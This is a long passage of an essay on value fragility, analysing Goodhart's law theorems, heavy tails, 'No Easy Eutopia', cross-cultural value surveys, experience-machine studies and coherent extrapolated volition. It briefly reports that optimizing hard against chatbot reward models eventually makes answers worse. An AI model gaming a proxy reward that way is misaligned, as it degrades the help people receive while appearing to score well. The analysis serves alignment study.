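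This need not be a disaster, but a second theorem gives two conditions under which it is. The first, loosely, is that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This can happen when each thing the robot adds is worth less than the last, or requires taking away more of something else. The second is that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. The person can then end up worse off than any level you name.

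One example is a website that recommends content. The person cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of all four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimizes this proxy, true value rises, levels off and then falls.

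The formulas in this example lead to a milder outcome than the theorem does. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the robot fully optimizes its two attributes, it raises them to about 7.1 each and lets the other two drop to zero, for a total of 14.1. The person still keeps 71% of the best total, as the cosine rule predicts. Pushing the missing attributes below zero would free no more resources, so the robot has no reason to do it. Unlimited harm requires attributes that can become far worse than absent, and some human values are like that. For instance, the absence of pleasure is neutral, but a machine indifferent to suffering might create enormous amounts of it.

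The model at first allows improvements that help everyone, such as sleeping in your bed instead of on the floor, although one critic said it rules them out. They are possible because the world may start out wasting resources. Once a hard optimizer has used up that waste, every further gain takes resources from something else.

The theorems matter for people if Anna gives no weight to something Ben cares about. If she gives every attribute some weight, she has a reason to stop before any of them reaches its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can do better by updating the proxy regularly, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react. This supports Grace's view that the speed of correction matters.

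### Searching among a great many options

A powerful agent can choose from far more than two goods. We can model its search by supposing that Anna and Ben each score a huge number of options. Both sets of scores are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are jointly normal with a correlation of r. Ben's expected score for an option is then r times Anna's, as with Lewis's correlated measures.

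Anna searches 100 options and takes her favourite, which scores about 2.5 on average. Ben's average score for it is 2.5r, and he could have expected 2.5 by choosing for himself. If Anna searches a million options, her favourite scores about 4.9 on average and Ben's average score for it is 4.9r. However many options she searches, Ben gets on average a share r of the possible gain over a random option. With r = 0.5, his shortfall compared with choosing for himself grows from about 1.25 to 2.4, even though he becomes better off.

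If a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing to Ben, a correlation of 0.8 between Anna's scores and his leaves him with 80% of his ideal. At that correlation, he loses nearly everything only if the differences between their scores have unusually long tails, or if the relation between the scores changes at the extremes.

### Heavy tails

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas, 2023) models optimization as choosing options with a high value of V + X, where V is the true goal and X is an independent error. If V is Ben's score for an option and X is Anna's score minus his, then V + X is Anna's score. When Anna looks for options she scores very highly, how highly Ben scores them depends on the distribution of X.

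A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a large number x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Wealth is heavy-tailed, unlike height. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, Ben's expected score falls back to that of a random option as Anna demands ever higher totals. The theorem needs a condition slightly stronger than heavy tails, which most standard heavy-tailed distributions meet. If the tail of X is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, Ben's expected score instead grows without limit.

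Suppose Anna accepts only options with a total above 10. Let V be normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let X exceed x with a probability of 1/x³. The chance that V alone exceeds 10 is about 1 in 10²³, while the chance that X does is 1 in 1,000. Nearly every option that passes therefore passes because of a large X, and such options are no better for Ben than average. If X were instead normal with the same spread as V, half of a total of 10 would come from V on average, so Ben would get 5.

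El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They prove that the effect of optimizing a measure on the goal depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the two, and that with a long tail, optimizing the measure can even harm the goal.

The shared part could also be heavy-tailed. If V and X are independent and have the same distribution, then by symmetry Ben gets half of the total on average. But with heavy tails, either V or X usually makes up almost all of the total, so Ben tends to get nearly everything or nearly nothing.

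Independence is the weakest assumption in these proofs, and several readers of Thomas's original post rejected it. One gave the example of smiles, which are good evidence of happiness until somebody fills the world with smiling dolls. The error there is nothing like random noise added to the value. Kwa and colleagues agree that real errors probably aren't independent, and they show how badly dependence can go. In their example, V is normal, and X is zero except where V lies between −1 and 1. Within that range, X is normal with a larger spread than V. Anna is right about Ben's values on average at every level of V, and X has light tails. But the highest totals all come from the range where she can be far off, so they go to options that are mediocre by Ben's standards. (The paper gives 0 as the limit of Ben's score. It is actually 1, because the selection favours the top of the range, but his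 gains still stop.)

There is a little evidence about which problem is more common in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers in place of human judges. The scores for tens of thousands of texts mostly followed a roughly normal distribution, with no clear sign of heavy tails. Yet earlier experiments had found that optimizing hard for such scores eventually makes the answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the error in the scores and the true value are not independent. Nobody seems to have measured the tails of moral disagreement between people.

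### A different relation at the extremes

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which relying on a measure can go wrong. The most relevant here is extremal Goodhart, which arises because extreme situations can work quite differently from ordinary ones.

For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, grew to 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and died at 22. Anyone who predicted his ability from the trend among ordinary players would have been badly wrong, because his height had a different cause and brought problems that ordinary tall people don't have.

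The normal model needs only one change to behave like this. Suppose Anna's and Ben's scores have a correlation of 0.8, but physical limits rule out every option for which the squares of the two scores add up to more than 25. As Anna's score rises, Ben's average score rises too, until it peaks at about 2.7 when hers is about 3.7. After that she can gain only by giving up things he wants, and at her maximum of 5 his score is zero. A quantilizer that picked at random from Anna's best 1% of options would almost never take her score past 3.7, and would leave Ben with about 2.1 on average.

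The correlation among ordinary options is 0.8 throughout, so Anna and Ben couldn't have discovered the problem by comparing their opinions about everyday life. Their interests conflict only near the limit. The real limit may not have this shape. The square-root example also has a limit, but Ben still keeps 92% at Anna's best point there. He loses everything here because Anna can reach her maximum within this limit only at a point that is worth nothing to him.

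### Worthless compared with what?

One reader questioned the word "catastrophic" in the heavy-tailed results, since Ben ends up no worse off than if nobody had optimized at all. The authors replied that the severity of a random outcome depends on the agent. If a weak agent acts at random, life goes on as before, but if a superintelligence puts the world into a random state, the result is a global catastrophe.

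The same ambiguity affects the claim that another person's ideal future would be nearly worthless to you. It could mean that the future achieves a small fraction of what was possible, or that it is hardly better than nothing. These are very different in a large universe. Suppose humanity now has one unit of resources, and Anna later gets a million units and uses them in a way that Ben values a thousandth as much per unit as his own ideal use. Ben loses 99.9% of the value his ideal future would have had. But Anna's future is still worth as much to him as a thousand units used exactly as he would wish, which is at least a thousand times the value of what exists today.

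Growth doesn't help when a necessary value is missing. If Ben thinks nothing matters without consciousness, a million units of unconscious machinery are worth no more to him than one. Yudkowsky's phrase "almost nothing of worth" fits such a future in both senses. The absolute sense is much harder to accept for his example of the best experience repeated forever, because that experience is by assumption very good.

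Grace also suggested that even if a somewhat misaligned agent locked in its own values forever, we might still recognize its future as a "wondrous utopia", just not the best one imaginable. A commenter replied that our world, with its plentiful food and clean water, would have looked like a utopia to our ancestors, yet we still want something better. Both can be right, because people who live in a very good world can have good reasons to want a much better one.

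### How much of the best future a good future achieves

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, ask how hard it is to get close to the best future. They deliberately use a relative scale, on which extinction without a morally valuable successor has a value of 0 and the best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great", and one worth more than 0.9 is a "eutopia". The values express attitudes to gambles, so if a future is worth 0.1 to you, you consider it exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of such extinction.

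They call a moral view easygoing if many futures come close to the best by its standards, and fussy if only a few do. More precisely, they consider futures in which humanity survives but people try no harder than today to bring about whatever is best. A view is fussy if mostly-great futures are very rare among these, say below 1%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, very happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one. People bargain instead of going to war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Many people would think this is about as good as the future could get. Moorhouse and MacAskill list ways it could still lose most of its possible value, and many of these are matters people already disagree about.

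People disagree about what well-being is. Some philosophers think only conscious experience counts, others add goods like knowledge and friendship, and others think well-being consists in getting what you want. The disagreement matters little in practice today, because money, health and education help on all three accounts. But a civilization that can design new minds could pursue one account alone. It might build machines that live in constant bliss without friends or autonomy, which someone who values friendship could see as an almost total waste. If only experience matters, it would be wasteful to support rich human lives with resources that could have produced more bliss. People also disagree about distant stars. Some environmentalists would leave them as an eternal nature preserve, while other people would see an empty planet as a lost opportunity for billions of good lives.

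Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of a future as a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, to show how much a single mistake could matter. If four factors are perfect and a fifth is 0.1, the average is 0.82 but the product is 0.1. In their toy model each factor is a random number between 0 and 1, and the figures they report match five factors. The expected value is about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them has a value of 0.48. If 0.48 is taken as the best feasible value, only about 1.5% of futures reach even half of it.

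These low numbers depend on drawing the factors at random, which someone who shares most of your values doesn't do. If Anna achieves 90% on each of Ben's five factors, he keeps 59% of the value, and at 99% he keeps 95%. With twenty factors at 90%, he keeps only 12%. The product model shows why value might be fragile, but how fragile it is between two people depends on the number of factors and on how far apart the two are on the factor where they differ most.

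### Bounded and unbounded views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue for fussiness more systematically. Some views place no upper limit on how good the world could be. On the most plausible of these, value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, so twice as many flourishing galaxies are twice as good. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that covered the entire Milky Way would therefore achieve only one 20-billionth of the maximum value, and the common-sense utopia far less. On the same view, though, a future that achieves 1% of the maximum contains as much value as 200 million perfect galaxies.

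Using all the galaxies isn't enough either, because some uses of resources may be far better than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that value per unit of resources has a fat-tailed distribution, like wealth or citations of scientific papers. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though they doubt he meant it literally. They also cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence, since a factor of two is far smaller than the gaps the argument needs, and we may learn little from the extremes of human experience about the minds a future civilization could build.

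Bounded views, which set an upper limit on value, seem more promising for the common-sense utopia. But if the limit applies to the universe as a whole, humanity can contribute only a tiny part of the total, and over such a small range a curved value function is almost a straight line. The view is then as demanding in practice as an unbounded one.

A limit on humanity's own contribution avoids this, but the view also needs a way to combine good and bad things. Suppose g star systems' worth of good has a value of g/(g + 1). A common-sense utopia around a single star then scores 0.5, and a trillion such systems score almost exactly 1. Now add one star system of equally intense misery. If good and bad things are scored separately with the same formula and the bad score is subtracted, the total drops from almost 1 to about 0.5. A second miserable system lowers it to about a third. On this view,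 a future can reach most of the possible value with relatively few good systems, but one or two miserable systems remove much of that value, even among a trillion good ones.

If the view first subtracts the bad from the good and applies the formula only to what is left, two miserable systems in a trillion make no noticeable difference. This is the one type of view that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider easygoing, and they think it has serious problems. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out a million galaxies of happiness, adding one happy star system would lift the score from 0, which is as bad as extinction, to 0.5. Views of this type can also favour extinction if a small risk of a very bad future outweighs a large chance of a good one.

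### Objections to the claim that most plausible views are fussy

*No Easy Eutopia* makes several concessions, including that its method covers only views that can compare any two prospects and that obey the standard axioms of expected utility. The method doesn't cover someone who thinks a world of music and a world of poetry are both excellent, but that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Many people may think about distant futures in this way.

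Fussy views also have consequences that are hard to accept. Under such a view, many futures that seem wonderful, even if guaranteed, are worse than a 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill say it seems "bizarre" to prefer a slim chance of eutopia to a guaranteed future that is extraordinarily good, but they think the alternative views are worse. A reader could equally treat the oddness as a reason to reject fussy views. The number of formulas that lead to fussiness isn't evidence that any of them is true.

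Uncertainty about which view is right makes the conclusion less secure. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a person gives equal credence to each of three views, an unbounded one on which the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 and two bounded ones on which it is worth 0.8. If the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is set equal on all three views, the average is about 0.53, so the utopia counts as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this way of averaging because it depends on the size of the universe. Under it, the unbounded view would have lost almost all its influence over choices of a fixed size when astronomers in the 1920s began to realize that the universe was far larger than they had thought. They prefer methods that give the unbounded view more weight, but they admit that comparing value across views is very difficult and don't insist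 on a strong conclusion.

Even if most views are fussy, other people might still leave us with much of what we value. Fussiness describes how rarely good futures come about when nobody is aiming for them, whereas value fragility describes what happens when somebody aims very hard at a target close to ours. In the normal model with a million options, fewer than one option in a hundred gives Ben even half of his best possible gain, so his target is narrow. Yet if his scores have a correlation of 0.8 with Anna's, her favourite option gives him 80% of that gain.

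Heavy tails might even help Ben. He loses out in the heavy-tailed results because the enormous numbers come from the difference between his scores and Anna's. If they come from the part that the two share, her search for the best option will also find something extraordinary for him. Suppose both value ecstasy like Russell's more than anything else in the universe. Then Anna's future will give Ben most of what he wants, even if they disagree about nearly everything else. He loses out if he doesn't care about ecstasy, or if he thinks friendship is what made it valuable and Anna is happy to produce it in minds without friendship. So to say how much a stranger's future would be worth, we need to know whether people leave out each other's values or only give them different weights.

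## Shared human nature and measured differences in values

Someone can accept the fragility thesis for machines and still trust strangers, arguing that humans hardly ever lack a whole value. On this view, all people inherit the same basic motives and differ mostly in how strongly they feel them. Weighting a value differently usually does far less harm than leaving it out, so a future shaped by another person should be much better for us than one shaped by a machine that lacks one of our values.

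Yudkowsky made the biological argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), seven months before he published *Value is Fragile*. He argued that much of what we take for granted in other minds comes from our shared biology. His aim was to stop readers from expecting it in other kinds of minds, rather than to reassure them about other people.

### Why complex machinery should be universal

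An adaptation is complex if it depends on many genes working together, as eyes and emotions do. Evolution has to build it one gene at a time. Suppose gene B is useful only to individuals who also carry gene A. While A is rare, B does almost nothing for most of its carriers, so it hardly spreads. B can spread only after A becomes nearly universal, and then a gene C that depends on both can follow.

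Sexual reproduction makes it hard for a set of genes that only work together to survive in a minority. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, so the combination soon breaks up. Yudkowsky imagines an adaptation that needs six genes, each of which 10% of the population carries independently of the others. Only one individual in a million has all six, and everyone else gets nothing from the ones they have, so natural selection barely favours any of them. Two complex designs can't compete within a species for long either, because the children would inherit mixed pieces of both.

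Single genes can still vary, and Yudkowsky compares this variation to a thin froth on a deep, still pool. Some birds, for example, have slightly smoother feathers than others of their species, but they all have wings.

He applies the same reasoning to the brain. If an emotion depends on many genes, every human should have it, except people in whom a mutation has disabled it. He allows one other exception, for differences between the sexes where selection has pushed men and women in opposite directions. He cites as evidence the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of traits found in every known culture, such as humour, storytelling, promises and sexual jealousy. He adds that people everywhere show joy, fear and anger with the same facial expressions, although psychologists have since disputed how uniform these expressions are.

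Sympathy and boredom are presumably complex adaptations too. If Yudkowsky is right, almost every stranger has both, but a machine would have them only if somebody put them there.

### Differences that the argument allows

Some readers who commented on the essay disputed its genetics. One pointed out that B can spread even if only 20% of the population carries A, as long as B does no harm on its own. Selection for B is then a fifth as strong, which may be enough. This correction is fair for a pair of genes, but the obstacle grows quickly as more genes are needed. A gene that needs five others, each carried by 20% of the population, would work in only one individual in 3,125.

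Another reader mentioned the cuttlefish *Sepia apama*, in which some males imitate females, so the species has two complicated ways of being male. Yudkowsky's defenders answered such examples by saying that all members of a species may carry the genes for every form, with a switch that selects one during development, just as men carry genes for building a uterus. This reply supports the claim about genes, but it gives less support to the idea that strangers share our values. That idea concerns what adults want, and a switch could produce adults who want different things.

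Kaj Sotala raises a broader objection in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), drawing on a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They accept that humans have probably not had time to develop new complex adaptations since they began to leave their ancestral environment some 50,000 years ago, but argue that minor adaptations can spread quickly and have powerful effects. They also claim that whole populations differ psychologically as a result. This is very controversial, and surveys of values can't test it because they don't separate genes from upbringing. The objection doesn't depend on this second claim, because a minor genetic change might make an existing emotion much stronger or weaker even though it can't build a new one.

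One commenter points out that even if pity is a complex adaptation, and nearly everyone has the machinery for it, we still don't know how much pity a given person will feel. Psychopaths seem to feel none. Yudkowsky's argument allows for such people, since one mutation can disable a mechanism that depends on many genes. Psychopathy need not arise that way, though, and psychologists often treat it as a matter of degree. Someone with very little pity may be almost as bad a ruler as someone with none. Similarly, in the earlier model where value is a product, Ben kept only 12% of the value when Anna gave poetry a weight of 1%.

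A gap like this can also go unnoticed. Another commenter mentions that perhaps 2% of people have trouble recognizing faces, and that this went unnoticed for a long time because they find ways to hide it and don't talk about it. People who lacked a value could probably hide that too, at least while they depended on others who expected it of them.

People with identical motives can also come into conflict, as Carlsmith's egoists, Bob and Sally, do. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay concludes that the overlap between all human desires may be rather small. Another says that the differences between people are still enormous from a human perspective, and that nobody can settle a moral dispute by appealing to something both sides already share.

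Culture is the largest gap in the argument. A reader asked whether the argument also applies to ideas, and someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that it does not. People can change many parts of an idea at once, while evolution has to proceed gene by gene. The argument therefore puts no clear limit on how much the values taught by different cultures can differ, and Hanson's later objection relies on culture being this pliable. We have to look at actual cultures to find out how much their values differ.

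### A ranking that most cultures share

Much of the evidence comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose questionnaire groups values into ten types. Benevolence covers helpfulness, honesty and loyalty towards people close to you, while universalism covers justice and equality for everyone. Stimulation covers excitement and a varied life, and is about as close as any of the types gets to what Yudkowsky calls boredom. The other types are self-direction, security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, tradition and power. Respondents rate specific values as guiding principles in their own lives, from 7 (supreme importance) down to 0 (not important), or −1 if the value is opposed to their principles.

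Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared samples from 63 nations: representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56, and about 19,000 college students from 54. In all three sets, benevolence ranked first on average, followed by self-direction and universalism. Power ranked last, just below stimulation and tradition.

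They then correlated each nation's ratings of the ten types with the average ratings from the other nations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two profiles had exactly the same shape. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students.

Africa was the main exception, with mean correlations of 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Every sample of black Africans put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance, as did the students from Fiji and the Philippines. Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that conformity matters more in large households, where people live close together with little privacy. Some of the gap may also come from poor measurement, because several value types were hard to tell apart in some samples from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria and Uganda.

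Even cultures that rank values similarly can differ a good deal in how much importance they give each one. American students, for example, rated universalism 1.7 standard deviations below the international norm for students, and teachers in Singapore rated self-direction 1.5 below the norm for teachers.

These are differences in how much weight values are given. Schwartz checked whether the questionnaire had missed a kind of value by asking researchers in 18 countries to add as many as six values that mattered in their own culture. All the additions correlated with types already in the questionnaire. *Measuring the refined theory of individual values* (2022) tested a newer questionnaire with 19 narrower values in 49 cultural groups, and could distinguish almost all 19 in every group. So cultures seem to recognize much the same kinds of values, as we would expect if the reply from human nature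 is right.

A value can have a high average rating even if some people lack it. If 10% of a sample rated honesty at 0 and the rest rated it at 6, the average would still be 5.4.

Putting a correlation of 0.9 into the models of the previous section does not show that strangers would leave us with nearly everything we value, because the ratings don't measure how much of one good people would trade for another. Suppose they did, and let two people's ratings of ten goods each have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. If every good has the square-root returns of the earlier example, each person keeps 99% of their best possible value when the other decides at a correlation of 0.9, and still keeps 94% at a correlation of zero. In this model, people keep most of that value because both give the goods positive weights, and their agreement on the ranking adds very little.

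Anthropologists' records provide a check that doesn't depend on questionnaires. For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched the records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 treated the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a sign of dominance.

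That is remarkable agreement about what counts in an act's favour. It is weaker evidence of what people do when these goods conflict, as respect for property and boldness did in the theft in Chuuk. Many of the seven also concern one's own family or group, so two societies could agree completely that helping your group is good and still go to war with each other.

### Neighbours and foreigners

The World Values Survey lets researchers compare individuals as well as national averages. A network of social scientists started it in 1981 and has since given a common questionnaire to nationally representative samples in almost 100 countries, which contain almost 90% of the world's population.

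In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) combined three data sets, covering 84,887 people in 62 countries, 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and 42,359 people from representative samples in 19 European countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that members of a culture share and that sets them apart from other cultures. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) summarize the result as showing that a person's country explains on average only 2–12% of the variation in individuals' values.

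This figure means that foreigners differ from you only slightly more than your neighbours do. If country explains 12% of the variation in a rating, the typical gap between two people from different countries is about 7% larger than between two people from the same country. If country explains 2%, the gap is 1% larger. These percentages don't measure how much people within a country differ, so they aren't evidence that people hardly differ. *Burnout among psychotherapists* (2022), which found a similar pattern in 12 European countries, concludes that people differ in their values regardless of where they come from.

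Measurement error makes the share of variation that lies between countries look somewhat too small, because careless or inconsistent answers add to the differences between individuals. A 2026 review, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, cites a study of 17 countries that measured how well answers to related questions agreed. Reliability was 0.77 for openness-to-change values and 0.75 for conservative values, so roughly a quarter of the variation may be noise. Removing that much noise would raise a 12% share to 16%, and most of the variation would still be within countries.

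Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, used World Values Survey data from 86,272 people in 60 countries to measure how much the answers of two groups overlap. They compared groups by country, religion, gender, age, education and income on 22 variables, including Schwartz's ten values, moral attitudes and trust. The average overlap was above 90%. For example, Yemenis trust science more than Americans do by about half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium-sized difference, yet the two groups' answers overlap by 80%. On the same question, answers from India and Libya overlap by only 42%, although people in both countries mostly trust science.

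Overlap statistics help correct exaggerated ideas about foreigners, but they compare whole populations. Suppose that in each of two countries half the people want only music and the other half want only poetry. The overlap between the countries is 100%, yet two people chosen at random disagree half the time. A dictator from either country who imposed his own preference would deny half of the other country the only thing they want. The fragility thesis depends on how much individuals differ, and especially on how many of them give no weight to something the rest of us need, which none of these statistics measures.

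### What people mean by their answers

An agent that reshapes the world has to bring about particular things, whereas people answering the questionnaires rate abstract words. Two people might both give equality a 6 and have very different societies in mind.

In the first of two studies, Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe typical situations in which a given value matters. They covered 23 values and found several meaningful differences between countries in the behaviours people described, and a lot of variation within each country. In the second study, 677 participants tried to match behaviours to the values that had prompted them. They succeeded even with examples that only people in another country had produced.

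That is fairly good news, because it suggests that many differences come from circumstances and that people can recognize their own values in what others do. But Hanel and colleagues also cite research on Turkey, where people value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less. In most of the European countries, people who valued equality more also tended to support gender equality more, whereas in Turkey the relation was slightly negative. A Turkish and a Swedish respondent with the same score for equality might both want power to promote it, and each could be dismayed by what the other did. Scott Alexander worried that people can agree on ordinary cases while having different concepts, and here the difference shows even in ordinary politics.

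People may also report what they think they ought to value. *What Kinds of Value Motives* distinguishes the values people personally hold from those their culture prescribes, and ratings of importance can mix the two. Schwartz and Bardi offer some evidence against this concern. Answers to the questionnaire predict how people vote, which occupations they choose and whether they cooperate. In Finland and Israel, people who liked to present themselves in a good light did not rate values as more important than other people did.

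But people vote, work and cooperate under conditions where they need one another. Someone who rates helpfulness a 7 may care about other people, or she may expect to want their help later. If she became powerful enough to need nobody, only the first motive would still give her a reason to help. Schwartz and Bardi's explanation of the ranking adds to this uncertainty, since they think benevolence comes first mainly because groups can't function without it. They also think people internalize it and act on it when nobody is watching, which would make it at least partly a terminal value, as Yudkowsky thinks novelty became for our ancestors. The survey doesn't measure how much of people's benevolence is terminal.

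Stimulation ranks eighth or ninth among Schwartz's ten values, although Yudkowsky puts boredom among the few things the future can't do without. He may have overestimated how much most people care about novelty. But boredom is also hard to measure, because ordinary life supplies some variety whether or not anyone seeks it, so people can depend on variety without making it a guiding principle. No respondent had to choose between a varied future and one excellent moment repeated forever. Consciousness isn't among the ten values, probably because all respondents already have it.

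### Would people enter the experience machine?

Researchers have asked people directly about one of Yudkowsky's examples, the mind that becomes its own experience machine. In Nozick's scenario, people who plug in to the machine don't know while inside that their experiences aren't real.

When the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's experience machine scenario to students in a 2014 study, 84% said they would not connect. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 77% said they would not enter the machine and 13% said they would. These results fit Yudkowsky's view that contact with reality matters to humans for its own sake, but they also show that a sizeable minority would give it up.

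Some people may refuse for reasons that have little to do with reality, though, such as distrust of the machine, worry about their families, or a preference for the life they have. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that about 29% of their participants would plug in, but about 53% would take a pill with a similar effect on their experiences. A pill is less frightening than a tank with electrodes and also leaves more of a person's ordinary life in place, so the difference between the two results doesn't show exactly what people objected to.

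Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario in a 2010 study. He asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and to say whether they would want to leave. If contact with reality outweighed everything else, nearly all of them should have chosen to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% wanted to stay. When he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% wanted to stay. When he said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, half wanted to stay.

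Preference for the status quo explains part of this pattern, since many people stay in whatever life they know. The prison version also shows that people will trade reality for comfort when reality is bad enough, as we would expect if they give reality some weight among other goods. Very few of these answers suggest that someone gives reality no weight, because even a person who enters Nozick's machine may value reality but think the pleasure is worth losing it.

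Yudkowsky's imagined mind would fill the future with nothing but experiences of this kind, but the surveys ask people only about their own lives. A philosopher who would enter the machine may still want everyone else to decide for themselves, and could strongly object to a ruler who connected people without asking. To find out whether such philosophers would ruin the future by Yudkowsky's standard, researchers would have to ask what they would choose for everyone else.

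## Whether people's idealized values converge

Surveys record what people value now, and most people have never thought hard about distant futures. Someone who trusts strangers can therefore reply that we should instead compare the values people would reach after enough learning and thought. A philosopher who would enter the experience machine might decide against it after a few more centuries of thought, or might persuade the rest of us to join her. If everyone ended up with nearly the same values, Carlsmith's premise of non-convergence would be false, and we would have little to fear from a stranger who acted on those values, however hard she optimized.

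### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His decision is for box A, but his "volition" is for box B, since he would choose B if he knew the facts. Working out someone's volition can take a longer chain of inference. If Fred has never heard of artificial intelligence, he would need years of education before he could say how to build an AI, and by then his present self might hardly recognize him.

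Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everyone alive. Yudkowsky proposed it as the initial goal of a superintelligent AI. The AI would model human minds and predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up farther together.

Knowing more would correct mistakes like Fred's. Thinking faster would correct poor reasoning, such as a plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes when another week's thought would produce a much simpler one. The wish to be a better person matters when desires conflict. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Without it he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's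 volition. Yudkowsky includes growing up together because people form their values in company, and a prediction of what each of us would become alone in a padded cell would miss that.

People's wishes also determine the procedure. If Fred would not want his hatred to count, the AI leaves it out, and if humanity would prefer a different procedure, the AI switches to it.

Yudkowsky uses three terms for ways such predictions can be doubtful. Spread is unpredictability, as when you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. Muddle is inconsistency, as when you would refuse a banana if you had one and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, you would need a long education first, and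 at a long distance, you would find the wish incomprehensible.

When people's predicted wishes conflict, the AI considers how strong and settled each wish is, as well as how many people hold it. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity can outweigh a weak and muddled preference held by 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. This may not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If humanity's future choices are unpredictable, the AI keeps the options open. If the whole prediction is too chaotic, it calls a programmer or shuts down. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing in this sense, and he rules out forcing an answer.

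By the time he finished the paper, he had revised part of this and decided that a strong enough agreement should be able to replace the procedure completely, without a compromise. He also guessed that people would want CEV to give civilization emergency first aid and leave the rest to them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, says the AI should act only to the extent that most existing people would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips, even if they disagree about much else.

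An AI with these limits could prevent disasters even if people's values never fully converged, but it would be safe because it left disputed matters alone. The fragility thesis is about an agent that also settles those matters, so the reply from reflection requires much more agreement than CEV does.

### How two people can be wrong about one standard

In 2008 Yudkowsky answered an objection from the philosopher Richard Chappell. Suppose one person says abortion is wrong and another says it isn't. If the first only means that his own morality forbids it, and the second only means that hers allows it, both can be right. They don't disagree, so they have no common question to settle by reflection.

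Yudkowsky replied that Bob doesn't automatically know what his own morality forbids. Yudkowsky compared a person's morality to a short computer program with an enormous output, because someone can have the program without knowing what it will produce. Bob could therefore be mistaken by his own standards. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, or he may be confused about consciousness and so be wrong about what counts as a person. He may also have rejected his Christian upbringing as a moral guide without noticing that it still influences his judgment.

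Suppose Sally and another person disagree about abortion. If their moralities are the same program, or close enough to give the same answer on abortion, at least one of them has made a mistake and they have something to argue about. If their programs really differ on this point, their mistake is believing that they mean the same thing by "wrong". Yudkowsky recommends assuming a common standard until there is evidence against it. He would say "we are only different optimization processes" about a paperclip maximizer, but not about a human whose arguments he dislikes. In his view, even a psychopath shares our standard if, once fully informed, he would take a pill to cure himself, though Yudkowsky admits that some psychopaths might refuse.

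This answers Chappell's objection by showing how people who seem to disagree about basic values could share a standard without knowing it, but it doesn't show that they do. Assuming that they do is sensible when arguing with a neighbour, because a neighbour has little power over the future if the assumption turns out to be false.

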